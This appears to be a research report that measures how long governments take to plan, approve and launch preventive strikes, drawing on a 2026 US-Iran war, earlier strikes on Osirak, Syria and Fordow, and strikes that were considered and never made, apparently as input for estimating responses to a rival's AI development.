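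In mid-January Trump nearly attacked for a different reason. Iran was violently suppressing protests, and he had threatened to intervene. An American official, quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump shelved Iran attack after ally warnings, diplomatic breakthrough*, said it was "really close" and that the military could have acted very fast. Trump held back after regional allies objected and diplomatic contacts opened. Mazzetti and colleagues write that the Pentagon was in no position to fight a long war, with no aircraft carriers in the region and too few air defences at its bases. Both accounts can be right if the forces available in January were enough for a quick strike but not for the war that might follow. On 14 January Netanyahu also asked Trump to wait until later in the month so that Israel could finish preparing its defences, and Trump agreed.

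The next day the Pentagon sent a carrier group from the South China Sea towards the Middle East, according to a chronology by The War Horse, a military news site. By mid-February the United States had enough forces in place for a campaign of several weeks. Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, were by then in indirect talks with Iran. Mazzetti and colleagues conclude that the talks gave Trump time to finish the build-up, so diplomacy probably delayed the attack by a few days at most.

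### The lobbying

Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, publicly supported diplomacy and said he would not let anyone use Saudi airspace to attack Iran. But in private he telephoned Trump several times in the month before the war to urge an attack, four people told The Washington Post (*Push from Saudis, Israel helped move Trump to attack Iran*, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer). The US build-up was meant to give Trump a choice, but the crown prince used it as an argument for attacking, saying Iran would come out stronger if the United States assembled such a large force and then did not use it.

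Netanyahu made his case in the White House Situation Room on 11 February. *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a second New York Times reconstruction republished by The Irish Times, reports that Trump replied, "Sounds good to me." Netanyahu and his officials had predicted that the two countries could destroy Iran's missile programme in a few weeks and that an uprising might then bring down the government. They also said Iran would be too weak to block the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's energy.

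American intelligence analysts tested these claims overnight. They reported that killing Khamenei and crippling Iran's armed forces were achievable, but that an uprising and a new secular government were not realistic. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, called the idea of regime change "farcical". Trump accepted their doubts about regime change but remained interested in the first two aims. The analysts could work much faster than the Americans who checked Israel's evidence about Syria in 2007, because they were judging a forecast about a country they already knew well.

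### The last ten days

On 18 February Caine presented options ranging from a limited strike to a campaign to topple Iran's government. Trump had seemed to favour a small attack, followed by a bigger one if Iran did not give up enriching uranium. Vice President JD Vance argued against a limited strike and said that if the United States attacked, it should "go big and go fast".

The second reconstruction, published in April, presents Vance as the strongest opponent of the war, who argued for overwhelming force only once he believed that Trump was set on a large campaign. This account is plausible, but Iran had not given in by April, so people close to Vance had a reason to stress his doubts.

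Mazzetti and colleagues report that the two governments first discussed Wednesday 25 February as the date for the attack. The White House postponed it to Thursday night to allow a last round of talks in Geneva, and then to Friday. Meanwhile, the CIA learned that Khamenei would be at his compound on Saturday morning, when other senior leaders were due to meet there, and the allies chose that time. The Irish Times says this intelligence greatly accelerated the attack. If the dates Mazzetti and colleagues give are right, the intelligence determined the final date but did not make the attack earlier.

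Trump held his last meeting on the war at about 5 p.m. on Thursday 26 February. Vance told him an attack was a bad idea but he would support it, and nobody else tried to stop him. "I think we need to do it," Trump said. Caine told him he had until 4 p.m. the next day to give the order.

On Friday Trump told reporters that he had not made a final decision, according to a timeline in Newsday (2026). He gave the order from his plane at 3.38 p.m., 22 minutes before the deadline, and it included the words "No aborts". A Reuters timeline in Al-Monitor (2026) gives the same time. The attack began at 1.15 a.m. in Washington (9.45 a.m. in Tehran), according to Lopez's Pentagon article *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*.

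### Was it a preventive attack?

The administration gave several reasons for the war, and not all of them fit the same kind of attack. An analysis by the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, lists stopping an imminent Iranian attack, destroying Iran's missiles, keeping it from getting nuclear weapons, ending its support for armed groups and changing its government.

The war would have been pre-emptive if Iran had been about to attack, but the evidence for this is weak. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that American intelligence agencies thought Iran was unlikely to pose an immediate threat to the US mainland within ten years. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told congressional leaders that Israel was going to attack anyway and that Iran would then retaliate against American forces, so it made sense to attack together. Some Democrats found this circular. The danger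 Rubio described came partly from Israel's plan to attack, which Trump could have tried to stop.

Netanyahu's main argument was preventive. He told the Americans that Iran would build more missiles and use them to shield its nuclear programme, which would make a later attack more dangerous. The missile part was stronger than the nuclear part. Everyone at the meeting accepted that Iran could add missiles and drones faster and more cheaply than the United States could add interceptors. But Trump had insisted since June 2025 that the bombing had "obliterated" the nuclear programme, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had no evidence that Iran had resumed enrichment.

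Other aims were not preventive in this sense. Trump called on Iranians to take over their government, and he justified the attack partly by Iranian actions going back to the hostage crisis of 1979. The United States Studies Centre calls the conflict a "war of choice" and thinks Trump attacked because Iran was unusually weak. Because the attack was only partly preventive, it is weaker evidence than Osirak of how a government reacts to a growing danger, but it still shows how long a large campaign takes to prepare.

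### Strikes halted during the war

Trump repeatedly threatened or ordered new attacks during the war and then called them off. The Associated Press had counted at least eight such halts by early August, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says he called off WWII-level strike after request from Gulf allies*. Most of the dates below come from Lidman's *Here’s how Trump has zig zagged with on-again, off-again strikes* (2026).

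| Halted in 2026 | Planned or threatened attack | How close it came | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Bridges and power plants | Less than 2 hours before Trump's deadline | Ceasefire until US strikes on 8 May |
| 18 May | A "major" strike | Unknown | US strikes again by 27 May |
| 11 June | A repeat of the previous night's strikes | About 3 hours | New US strikes on 7 July |
| 1 August | A large air campaign | Less than 24 hours | Sanctions and a blockade, as of late August |

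The strike called off on 11 June is the best documented. On 10 June Trump held a Situation Room meeting to consider a massive attack, according to Israel National News' *Trump convenes meeting to debate major new strikes on Iran* (2026). American forces bombed Iranian air defences and communications that night. The next day Trump threatened to hit Iran "VERY HARD TONIGHT" and to seize Kharg Island, its main oil terminal. A few hours later he announced a deal and cancelled the attack.

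The Jerusalem Post's *US army was reportedly only hours from striking Iran* reports that two officials told NBC the military had received the order to strike and the navy had prepared its munitions. The officials said the cancellation surprised the military more than the threats had. Netanyahu was reportedly surprised too. The attack that Trump cancelled was much smaller than the one he had threatened. Eichner (2026), in *US military was 3 hours from Iran strike*, adds that Kharg Island was not among the targets, and that Trump had never approved the military's contingency plans for attacking and even invading it.

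The larger attack took longer to prepare and to cancel. On Friday 24 July, after 13 days of bombing, Trump ordered the military not to strike that night. Axios' *Trump ordered military not to conduct strikes in Iran Friday* (2026) reports that Israel had been expecting a massive American attack and learned of the order only that evening. Trump announced a pause in the bombing on 27 July.

Two days later, at the White House, Trump and Netanyahu planned a new attack, according to an Israeli Channel 12 report summarised by the Libertarian Institute, which opposes American military intervention. The attack was due on Sunday 2 August. On Saturday Mohammed bin Salman, who had urged Trump to attack in February, warned him that Iran might retaliate against American allies in the Gulf. Axios' *Trump cancels Iran attack, citing progress in negotiations* (2026) adds that Qatar, the United Arab Emirates,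 Turkey and Pakistan had also called for restraint. Trump cancelled the attack that evening. He later said it would have been "the biggest attack since World War II" (Madhani and Magdy, 2026, *After canceling Iran strikes, Trump says negotiations will resume Monday afternoon*).

Alhurra's *Seventy-Eight Hours to Stand Down* (2026) describes a decision that took 78 hours. The article gives the wrong day for the cancellation and calls the 24 July meeting the turning point, although it took place eight days before the cancellation. The article probably treats the two halts as one. The figure is still plausible, because 78 hours before Saturday evening was Wednesday afternoon, and Trump and Netanyahu reportedly planned the attack that day.

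With forces in place, the United States could go from discussing an attack to being ready to launch it in one to four days. These were new strikes in a war that had already begun, so they are weak evidence of how long a government at peace would need. It is also uncertain whether Trump meant to carry out all of them. The officials' accounts show that the order in June was real, but the evidence for the plan for May is mainly Trump's own statements.

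Cancelling a strike did not delay the United States much, because the forces stayed where they were. American strikes resumed within nine days of the halt in May and 26 days after the halt in June. Iran could therefore take little assurance from an announcement that an attack had been called off.

### Comparison with June 2025

| Clock | Start in 2026 | February 2026 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
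| First evidence to strike | Netanyahu's request, December 2025 | 2 to 3 months | 1½ to 2½ years |
| Confirmation to strike | No clear date | Unknown | About 5 weeks |
| Approval in principle to strike | Between the meetings of 11 and 26 February | 31 hours to 17 days | 4 days |
| Final order to strike | 3.38 p.m. on 27 February | 9 hours 37 minutes | Less than 7 hours |

For the 2026 attack, the first clock starts only at the first serious proposal, because the United States had already bombed Iran eight months earlier and did not need to discover a new danger. The third clock is uncertain because several advisers thought Trump had effectively decided weeks before the attack and left only the date open.

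Moving forces took much longer in 2026. Trump now expected the campaign to last weeks, and the Pentagon had to protect about 40,000 troops in the region from retaliation. Caine said planning for the campaign had taken months, and in some cases years, so the month of deployments was only the last part of the preparation.

The approval stage may have been faster than in 2025. If Trump decided at the meeting of 26 February, the attack began 31 hours later, compared with four days in 2025. If he decided on 11 February, he took longer than in 2025, but he spent part of that time waiting for forces to arrive.

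### Whether speed drowned out the warnings

Caine warned Trump that a large war would use up American munitions, especially missile interceptors, and that securing the Strait of Hormuz would be very difficult. Vance raised both problems too. Days before the attack, Trump asked Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, whether a full-scale attack was the right move. She warned that Iran would probably try to close the strait and attack American forces, and that killing Khamenei could produce a harder-line government. The Wall Street Journal disclosed her warning in August, and Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) summarises that report.

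Much of this came true. Iran attacked ships in the strait, and Khamenei's son succeeded him. Trump had said the war would be over within six weeks. By late August it had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members.

The accounts of warnings about the strait date from April and August, after it had closed, and people who leak warnings after a war has gone badly want to show that they were right. The evidence for Caine's other warnings is better because it is earlier. The War Horse lists a report from 23 February, before the war, that he had told Trump an attack would put troops at risk. Within days of the first strikes, Mazzetti and colleagues described his concern about munitions.

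Trump had time to consider these risks, since his advisers discussed the war for more than two weeks after Netanyahu's presentation. He dismissed the risk that Iran would close the strait because he assumed it would capitulate first. Iran's weak response to the bombing of June 2025 had encouraged him to expect a quick war. A slower decision might not have changed that belief.

The secrecy that helped Trump decide quickly probably also made the planning worse. The treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to manage an oil shortage, were not in the planning group. Ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) reports that the reduced National Security Council bypassed the usual planning between departments, which raised concerns about coordination and about threats to the Strait of Hormuz. A fuller review might not have stopped the attack, but it could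 have produced a better plan for keeping the strait open.

At the meeting of 24 July, Vance and Caine again warned Trump that the war was using up interceptors, according to Alhurra. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, replied that a bigger offensive would save interceptors by destroying Iran's launchers. This time Trump decided against the offensive. CNA's *Iran says it still controls strait, not seeking talks* (2026) says instead that he did so because senior officers had told him bombing had achieved all it could. On either account, he gave military advice more weight than he had in February, after five months in which Iran had neither surrendered nor reopened the strait.

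## Strikes that were considered and never made

Most of the intervals measured so far come from governments that carried out a strike. Other governments considered one for months or years and then dropped it, or never reached a decision. Leaving them out distorts estimates of how long a decision takes and exaggerates the chance that considering a strike will lead to one.

### The United States and China, 1963 to 1964

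On 10 January 1963 President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy would find a nuclear-armed China intolerable, and that the United States should be ready to act unless China gave up its programme. Bundy later described such discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". But in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to show that the Pentagon drew up a plan of attack.

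In February a senior Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how the United States might force China to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. They answered on 29 April with a list of measures that went as far as using a tactical nuclear weapon. In their covering memo, they called open military force "unrealistic" and warned that China might retaliate if the United States acted without Soviet approval. Kennedy then sought that approval, and in July his envoy raised the matter in Moscow with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Khrushchev showed no interest and expected China to become "more restrained" once it had the bomb.

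On 31 July the Pentagon asked the chiefs to plan a conventional air attack on China's nuclear sites. They finished in mid-December, four and a half months later. The plan required a large number of sorties, which probably explains why the chiefs also suggested looking into a nuclear attack. Meanwhile, the CIA studied sending in Taiwanese commandos by air. Kennedy doubted that aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men could reach such distant sites without being shot down.

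No civilian official had yet examined in detail whether a strike was worthwhile. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he completed a study of possible attacks, in which he found that a strike might gain four or five years but could miss undiscovered sites, and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

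On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson, who had taken office after Kennedy's assassination, accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China test a bomb rather than take "unprovoked unilateral" military action. The advisers left open an attack if war broke out and proposed asking the Soviet Union again about joint action. The Soviet ambassador turned Bundy down on 25 September, and China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

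The option had been open for 20 months, and the Pentagon had a finished plan for the last nine of them, so lack of time does not explain why the United States did not strike. Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, suggests that Johnson may have decided it was too late to stop China. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that he approved an approach to Moscow the same day, which might have led to joint military action. He also wanted to avoid a war with China and was campaigning for election as the peace candidate.

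President Johnson had less time than he knew. American analysts assumed that China's bomb would use plutonium, and in late August the CIA expected no test before the end of the year. But China used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had said might be impossible to complete. The plant had produced its first satisfactory weapons material in January, and workers assembled a complete device on 19 August. A strike ordered in September might have come too late to prevent the test.

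### The United States and North Korea, 1994

South Korea seriously considered raiding North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon as early as 1991, according to Fuhrmann. Officials under the first President Bush wanted to rule out force because they thought even discussing it could endanger their diplomacy. International inspectors then found irregularities at North Korean plants, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the spring of 1994 it began unloading reactor fuel that could have supplied plutonium for several bombs.

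The Pentagon prepared a plan to destroy the complex. William Perry, then defence secretary, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". The crisis lasted about 19 months from the March 1993 announcement, but an attack was a serious prospect mainly in May and June 1994. In mid-June the former president Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang and reopened negotiations. In October the two countries signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea stayed in the treaty in return for new reactors.

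In 1994 the United States considered striking North Korea's nuclear facilities but did not, because of the expected harm from a war in Korea and the chance of a deal. Time mattered less, because the fuel had to cool before North Korea could extract plutonium from it, which gave diplomats some time to negotiate. They reached an agreement, but it did not end the danger permanently, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

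### Israel and Iran, 2010 to 2012

Benjamin Netanyahu and his defence minister, Ehud Barak, pressed for an attack on Iran's nuclear sites between 2010 and 2012. In recorded interviews that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, Barak named a different obstacle for each year. In 2010 the chief of staff told them the armed forces were not ready. In 2011 two ministers whose support they needed, Moshe Ya'alon and Yuval Steinitz, had second thoughts. In 2012 the planned date clashed with a joint exercise with American forces. Barak was speaking from memory, and he attributed the restraint mostly to other people.

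Fuhrmann and Kreps noted in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) that the last two directors of the Mossad had suggested that a nuclear-armed Iran would not threaten Israel's existence.

If Barak is right, lack of preparation stopped the attack in 2010. Israel then let a deadline pass. Barak warned that Iran was moving centrifuges into the mountain at Fordow, where Israeli bombs could not reach them, and in March 2012 Netanyahu said that nobody could "afford to wait much longer". But in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, a campaign that the BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) compares with Israel's earlier raids. A researcher listing cases in 2013 might reasonably have recorded a decision not to strike, even though the decision was still open.

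### How often consideration led to a strike

Fuhrmann's history of attacks on nuclear programmes describes enough cases for a rough count. The table lists pairs of countries in which one considered attacking the other's nuclear sites. It includes only cases where the two were not already at war and Fuhrmann classified the target as not yet having nuclear weapons.

| Possible attacker | Target | When | Result |
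|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | 1963–64 | No strike |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | No strike |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | No strike |
| Israel | Iraq | 1977–81 | Strike |
| India | Pakistan | 1982, 1984 and 1986–87 | No strike |
| Pakistan | India | 1984 | No strike |
| South Korea | North Korea | 1991 | No strike |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | No strike |
| Israel | Syria | 2007 | Strike |
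| Israel | Iran | From about 2010 | Strike in 2025 |
| United States | Iran | By 2012 | Strike in 2025 |

By 2012 only two of these 11 pairs had led to a strike. The figure is now four, although the strikes of 2025 did not start from a settled peace. The true proportion is probably lower than four in 11, because governments can keep a rejected plan secret. Historians did not publicly document Kennedy's interest in attacking China until 1988, and more recent rejected plans may still be classified.

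The count also depends on what qualifies as serious consideration. The political scientist Rachel Whitlark counts a leader as having considered force only if the leader involved part of the national security apparatus and asked for studies of whether an attack was feasible. By that standard, she finds that five American presidents faced a clear nuclear threat and did not consider force. Volpe questions her classification of Lyndon Johnson, who may not have asked for studies because Kennedy had already ordered them. Whitlark also puts George W. Bush in this group for Syria, although his advisers debated a strike in front of him before he refused in 2007.

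### What distinguished the cases

In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps' analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of a history of violent conflict. This confirms the arithmetic but does not show that the cases were well chosen. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press reports implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. Israel began its campaign only after the two countries had attacked each other directly, which fits Fuhrmann and Kreps' argument.

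A government's willingness to act alone seems to matter more to whether it strikes than a history of violence with the target. The United States sought Soviet help against China, the Soviet Union sought American help against South Africa, and India hoped for a joint operation with Israel against Pakistan, but none of these attacks took place. Israel also asked for help, from Iran against Iraq and from the United States against Syria, and attacked anyway when they refused. Past violence is a weaker guide, since the United States had fought both China and North Korea in the Korean War, and India had fought Pakistan repeatedly, yet the strikes they considered were never made.

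Whitlark, in *All Options on the Table*, attributes the difference mainly to leaders' beliefs. Kennedy thought the spread of nuclear weapons would be catastrophic and doubted that the United States could deter a nuclear-armed China, while Johnson had more faith in deterrence. The comparison is useful because the two presidents faced the same Chinese programme within a few months of each other. Their beliefs explain why Kennedy took the idea more seriously, but he died before China's test, so nobody knows whether he would have attacked.

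Whitlark also argues that the beliefs of Israeli prime ministers matter a great deal because they have wide latitude over such decisions, according to Georgia Tech. If Barak's account is accurate, the events of 2010 to 2012 count against this, because a prime minister and a defence minister who both wanted an attack could not overcome opposition from the military and their own colleagues.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains the cases by how well a state can observe its rival's military investments. In the paper's mathematical model, a state considers a military investment that would greatly increase its power. If its rival can observe the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and there is no war. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish it before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack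 without conclusive evidence of an investment.

The model does not estimate how often governments strike, but it shows why a case without a strike can be hard to interpret. North Korea may have accepted the 1994 deal partly because it feared an attack. If so, the American plan helped achieve its purpose, and it would be misleading to record the case as a failure to act. Other governments may never have started a bomb programme because they expected a rival to destroy it, and those cases do not appear on any list.

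### How the missing cases change an estimate

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten governments have each seriously considered a preventive strike. Four attacked, three decided against it, and three are still undecided.

| Result | Months since the government began considering a strike |
|---|---|
| Strike | 3, 5, 8 and 12 |
| Decision not to strike | 6, 14 and 20 |
| Still undecided | 18, 24 and 36 so far |

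A researcher who studied only the strikes would find that governments take seven months on average, with a median (the middle value when the times are in order) of six and a half months. For all ten governments, the median time to reach any decision is 13 months, twice as long. The three undecided governments, which statisticians call censored cases, do not affect this median because they have all already taken longer than 13 months. But nobody can calculate an average for all ten until those three decide.

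Whether leaving out the refusals makes governments look faster than they are depends on how long the refusals took. If each of the three had taken a week, the median for all ten governments would be six and a half months, the same as for the strikes alone. Actual refusals vary widely in length. The United States took 20 months to decide against attacking China and 86 days to decide against attacking Syria.

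The error from counting only completed strikes is more consistent when estimating whether a government would strike before a deadline. Only two of the ten governments struck within six months, so the chance of meeting a six-month deadline in this sample is 20 per cent, however long the refusals took. Counting only the four completed strikes would put it at 50 per cent.

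## Plans, weapons and rehearsals prepared in advance

In December 1963 the Pentagon finished a plan for bombing China's nuclear sites, and no president ever used it. In June 2025 it had plans for bombing Iran's, and American forces struck four days after Trump approved them. A finished plan does not cause a government to attack, but preparation may set the shortest time in which it can, because some of the work takes years and can't be done during a crisis.

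### How the United States writes a contingency plan

The combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations in each region, write most American contingency plans. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assign each command the dangers it must plan for. The command's staff analyse the mission and propose assumptions, develop a concept for the operation, and then write the full plan. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Management and Review of Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan (JSCP)-Tasked Plans* (2011), a formal review follows each step. The secretary approves every plan, but commands present only the most important ones to the secretary and the chairman. They present others to more junior officials or to nobody. Officials periodically review approved plans and decide whether to refine, adapt, drop or carry out each one.

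Military plans vary widely in how much work has gone into them. *Joint Planning* (2017), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's planning manual, distinguishes four levels of detail. At the lowest, a commander compares courses of action and recommends one, sometimes in only a briefing or a memorandum. At the highest, the staff write a complete operation plan with a schedule for moving units to the region. A news report that the military "has plans" to attack a country therefore gives little indication of how soon it could do so.

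Commands also have to keep their plans current. The 2011 instruction calls for an immediate review if the enemy's capabilities, American resources, alliances or the leaders' tolerance for risk change significantly. If little has changed, a command can ask to do a routine review on paper, but it must ask at least three months ahead. The chiefs discourage two paper reviews in a row because doing so stifles discussion of the plan.

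In a crisis, planners go through the same steps faster. The chairman requests options in a warning order, the regional commander recommends one, and the president or the defence secretary chooses. The commander's staff then write an operation order, and forces attack only after a separate order to execute it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect planners to use an existing plan where they can, although one "almost never completely aligns" with the crisis.

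A contingency plan relies on assumptions, including which forces will be available. In a crisis, officials have to assign real units, which other commanders may also need. The president can save time by moving forces before deciding whether to use them, as Trump did in early 2026.

### Official planning times

The official cycle for a contingency plan used to last up to 24 months. Robert Klein, a war planner on the Joint Staff, wrote in 2007 that this was too slow for a fast-changing world. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, started a reform called Adaptive Planning in August 2003. It was meant to cut the cycle to less than 12 months, with a goal of six, according to Hase's *Adaptive Planning, Understanding Organizational Workload to Capability/Capacity Through Modeling and Simulation*. The reformers hoped eventually to write contingency plans in days and crisis plans in hours.

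| | Contingency plan | Plan made in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional process | Up to 24 months | Days to months |
| Goals of the reform | Under 12 months, then 6, eventually days | Hours |
| Manual of 2017 | Normally 6 months or more | Hours, days or up to 12 months |

In *The Downfall of Adaptive Planning* (2012), Price, an air force officer with experience of war planning, wrote that the reform had failed. He reported that even the 12-month target did not survive. The number of trained planners had not grown, most of the promised software never appeared, and plans still ran to more than 1,000 pages. Reviewers sent hundreds of comments about matters such as spelling. Price wanted officers to spend less effort on process and more on strategic thinking, so he had a reason to describe the process at its worst. But Klein, who supported the reform, made similar complaints about the old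 system.

The 2017 manual lists the time available to planners rather than the time they need. It adds that no planning activity has a fixed length, and that in a crisis commanders may have to choose a course of action, publish a plan and prepare forces "in as little as a few days". This is not evidence that a staff can do the work well in that time. The historical cases are a better guide to that.

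| Planning task | Starting point | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| United States: air attack on China's nuclear sites, 1963 | No finished plan | 4½ months, for the document alone |
| Israel: large air attack on Syria's reactor, 2007 | No plan | About 10 weeks, until forces were ready |
| Israel: smaller raid on the same reactor, 2007 | Existing large plan | A little over a month, by the air force's estimate |
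| Israel: campaign against Iran, 2024–25 | Older plans for nuclear sites | About 6 months |
| United States: repeat of the previous night's strikes on Iran, June 2026 | Forces already fighting | Less than a day |

All of these times are far below 24 months. The U.S. Army's *All According to Plan* explains that in peacetime a command works on many plans at once, waits for reviews, and follows procedures meant to produce polished documents. A staff with one urgent task can skip much of this, so the official cycle is a poor estimate of how long planning takes once leaders want a plan.

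The ten weeks Israel took to prepare its strike in Syria are the best evidence of how quickly a capable air force can get ready to attack a target it has only just identified. But the target was one building in a neighbouring country, and Israel already had the aircraft, bombs and crews.

### Studying the target and finding the aircraft

Israel had none of these advantages when it began to study Osirak. Its intelligence services formed a joint group called New Era, which included scientists from the atomic energy commission. Israel Defense describes the work of one military intelligence officer in the group, who began working on the case in late 1976. By mid-1977 the services had images of the excavation and a plan of the project, but they didn't learn important details of the building's structure until 1980. By May of that year the officer's section had completed most of its work, about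 three and a half years after he started.

Getting the aircraft took almost as long. Israel ordered its F-16s in August 1977, according to Time, and received the first in July 1980, almost three years later. It would have waited until 1982 if the sale to Iran had not been cancelled.

The air force also lacked tankers. SOFREP's *35 years on, IAF pilots recall daring mission* reports that Israel's own refuelling system would not be operational until 1982 and that Israel could not rely on American tankers. Waiting for the system would have delayed the strike until after the reactor's expected start-up in 1981. Instead, technicians found ways to extend the F-16s' range, but the pilots still had very little fuel to spare. A government can sometimes save a year by doing without a piece of equipment, but this puts its crews at greater risk.

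### The bomb for Fordow

Of these strikes, the American attack on Fordow took the longest to prepare. Five days afterwards, Dan Caine told reporters that in 2009 an officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which specialises in underground targets, saw photographs and secret intelligence of a large construction project in Iran (Lopez, 2025, *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*). The officer was ordered to study it, and a colleague soon joined him.

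The two officers concluded that the United States had no weapon that could reach inside the plant. They then worked with industry on the GBU-57, the bunker buster that American aircraft dropped in June 2025. The developers carried out hundreds of test shots and dropped many full-size bombs on realistic targets. Caine said they did all this to destroy Fordow.

Caine was defending the success of the strike at the time, and he didn't say when the bomb was ready. The 15 years he mentioned run from the first study to the attack and include a period when an international agreement limited Iran's programme. The bomb must have taken less time, perhaps much less. Iran brought the plant into use in only a few years. The United States publicly disclosed the site in September 2009, and Iran acknowledged in January 2012 that it had begun enriching uranium there, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

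A government that discovered during an AI takeoff that none of its weapons could reach the target almost certainly could not repeat this work in a few months. If its existing weapons were good enough, the 15 years would be irrelevant to how much time it needed.

### What rehearsal adds

For the Osirak raid, the Israeli air force built a full-scale model of the reactor area in the Sinai Desert. An officer told Time that selected pilots practised there until they knew "every tree and house" near their route. The United States said it did not detect these rehearsals. Twelve Israeli pilots had learned to fly the F-16 in Utah before the first aircraft reached Israel, so their training began at least 11 months before the raid. The training probably delayed the raid very little, because the pilots practised while ministers argued and postponed the attack.

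A late change to the team suggests that the practice helped. Iftach Spector, who commanded the squadron, persuaded the chief of staff to let him replace a junior pilot, although Spector had not done the full training. Fourteen of the 16 bombs hit the reactor, and Spector dropped the two that missed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He was a celebrated fighter pilot, so a lack of practice is a more likely explanation than a lack of skill, though two bombs are too few to prove it.

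A real attack can serve as a rehearsal for a later one. Israel's raid on Iran in October 2024 gave its air force experience of a large attack at that distance, eight months before it attacked the nuclear sites. But the defender also learns from a real attack. An exercise can also hinder an attack, as Barak says the joint exercise with American forces did in 2012.

### Arrangements that have to wait

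Some preparations depend on other governments. Military staffs can assume that a neighbour will open its bases or airspace, but only political leaders can get its agreement, and the neighbour can still refuse when access is needed. Saudi Arabia publicly ruled out the use of its airspace before the 2026 war. Israel's route to Iran became safer in December 2024 because the Syrian government fell, which military planners could not have arranged.

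Forces are also hard to keep in position for long. An aircraft carrier or an air defence unit waiting near one enemy is unavailable elsewhere, and its arrival may warn the target. In early 2026 the United States needed about a month to assemble the forces for its campaign.

### Whether preparation explains speed

Governments that were ready to attack varied enormously in how long they waited before doing so. If preparation were the main cause of speed, their delays should have been similarly short.

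| Case | Point of readiness | Time from then to the strike |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Plan finished, mid-December 1963 | No strike in the 10 months before China's first test |
| Israel and Osirak | First date set for the raid, November 1980 | 6 to 7 months |
| Israel and Syria | Forces report that they are ready, early June 2007 | About 3 months |
| Israel and Iran | Plans ready, April 2025 | 6 to 10 weeks |
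| United States and Iran, 2026 | Enough forces in the region, mid-February | About 2 weeks |
| United States and Iran, 2025 | Plan largely in place, 19 June | 2 days |

These points of readiness are not strictly comparable, since a government with only a finished document is much less prepared than one whose air force is waiting for an order. But the differences are too large to come from preparation alone. Leaders also used the time to consult allies, negotiate, overcome cabinet opposition or wait for a better plan.

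The United States also took a long time to invade Iraq despite having a plan. In November 2001 Rumsfeld asked Tommy Franks, who led Central Command, to show him the existing plan. Klein writes that it required 500,000 troops and a build-up lasting months. Rumsfeld wanted to know how the military could attack at short notice, and what would change if the president accepted more risk. The invasion began in March 2003, almost 16 months after the meeting. An invasion is a much larger task than an air strike, and diplomacy took up part of those months, so the case is weak evidence of how long a raid takes. But it shows that even an approved plan can require months of build-up before an attack.

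Some hurried attacks also count against the claim. Iran attacked Osirak ineffectively with rockets and guns in September 1980, about a week after Iraq invaded. Israel's smaller raid on Syria's reactor in 2007 was designed that summer, but it succeeded because the air force already had everything except the plan. A government with suitable forces and a simple target can therefore improvise a plan in weeks, but it can't improvise the forces.

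The time that preparation saves is harder to estimate. Almost every government that carried out a successful strike had prepared for it, so there are few unprepared governments to compare. Governments that were unable to attack may have dropped the idea and left little record of it. Israel's decision not to attack Iran in 2010, as Barak described it, is a rare case in which a lack of preparation seems to have stopped a strike. Governments also prepare most carefully against the enemies they fear most, and might have acted faster against those enemies anyway.

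Preparation can even delay a strike if leaders think they have time to prepare more, as Barak did over Syria in 2007 and Netanyahu did over Iran in January 2026.

The evidence best supports the view that a government's level of preparation determines how soon it can strike, while political decisions usually account for the rest of the time. If leaders decide quickly, as Trump did in June 2025, preparation can make possible an attack within days that otherwise would not happen at all. It helps much less when leaders are still arguing about whether the danger is real.

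### How plans fail

Plans go out of date. The Iraq plan that Rumsfeld saw in 2001 dated from 1996 and was last updated in 1998. He quickly pointed out that its assumptions no longer matched current intelligence. Price borrows a more general objection from writers on business strategy, that planners have to assume the world will "hold still" while they work. The remedy Klein describes is to review the most important plans at least every six months. That might be often enough for a slowly growing nuclear programme, but a rival's AI could change greatly between reviews.

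Frequent review cannot catch every error in a plan. The Osirak pilots meant to take their bearings from an island in a lake, but recent rain had submerged it. The leader missed the landmark, began his dive late and had to circle back.

Israel also attacked on a Sunday because it believed the foreign technicians would have the day off. Most of them had worked that day but left before the bombs fell. An Israeli intelligence officer had studied telephone call patterns from the site and reported that some work took place on Sundays. He never learned whether anyone used his findings, according to Israel Defense.

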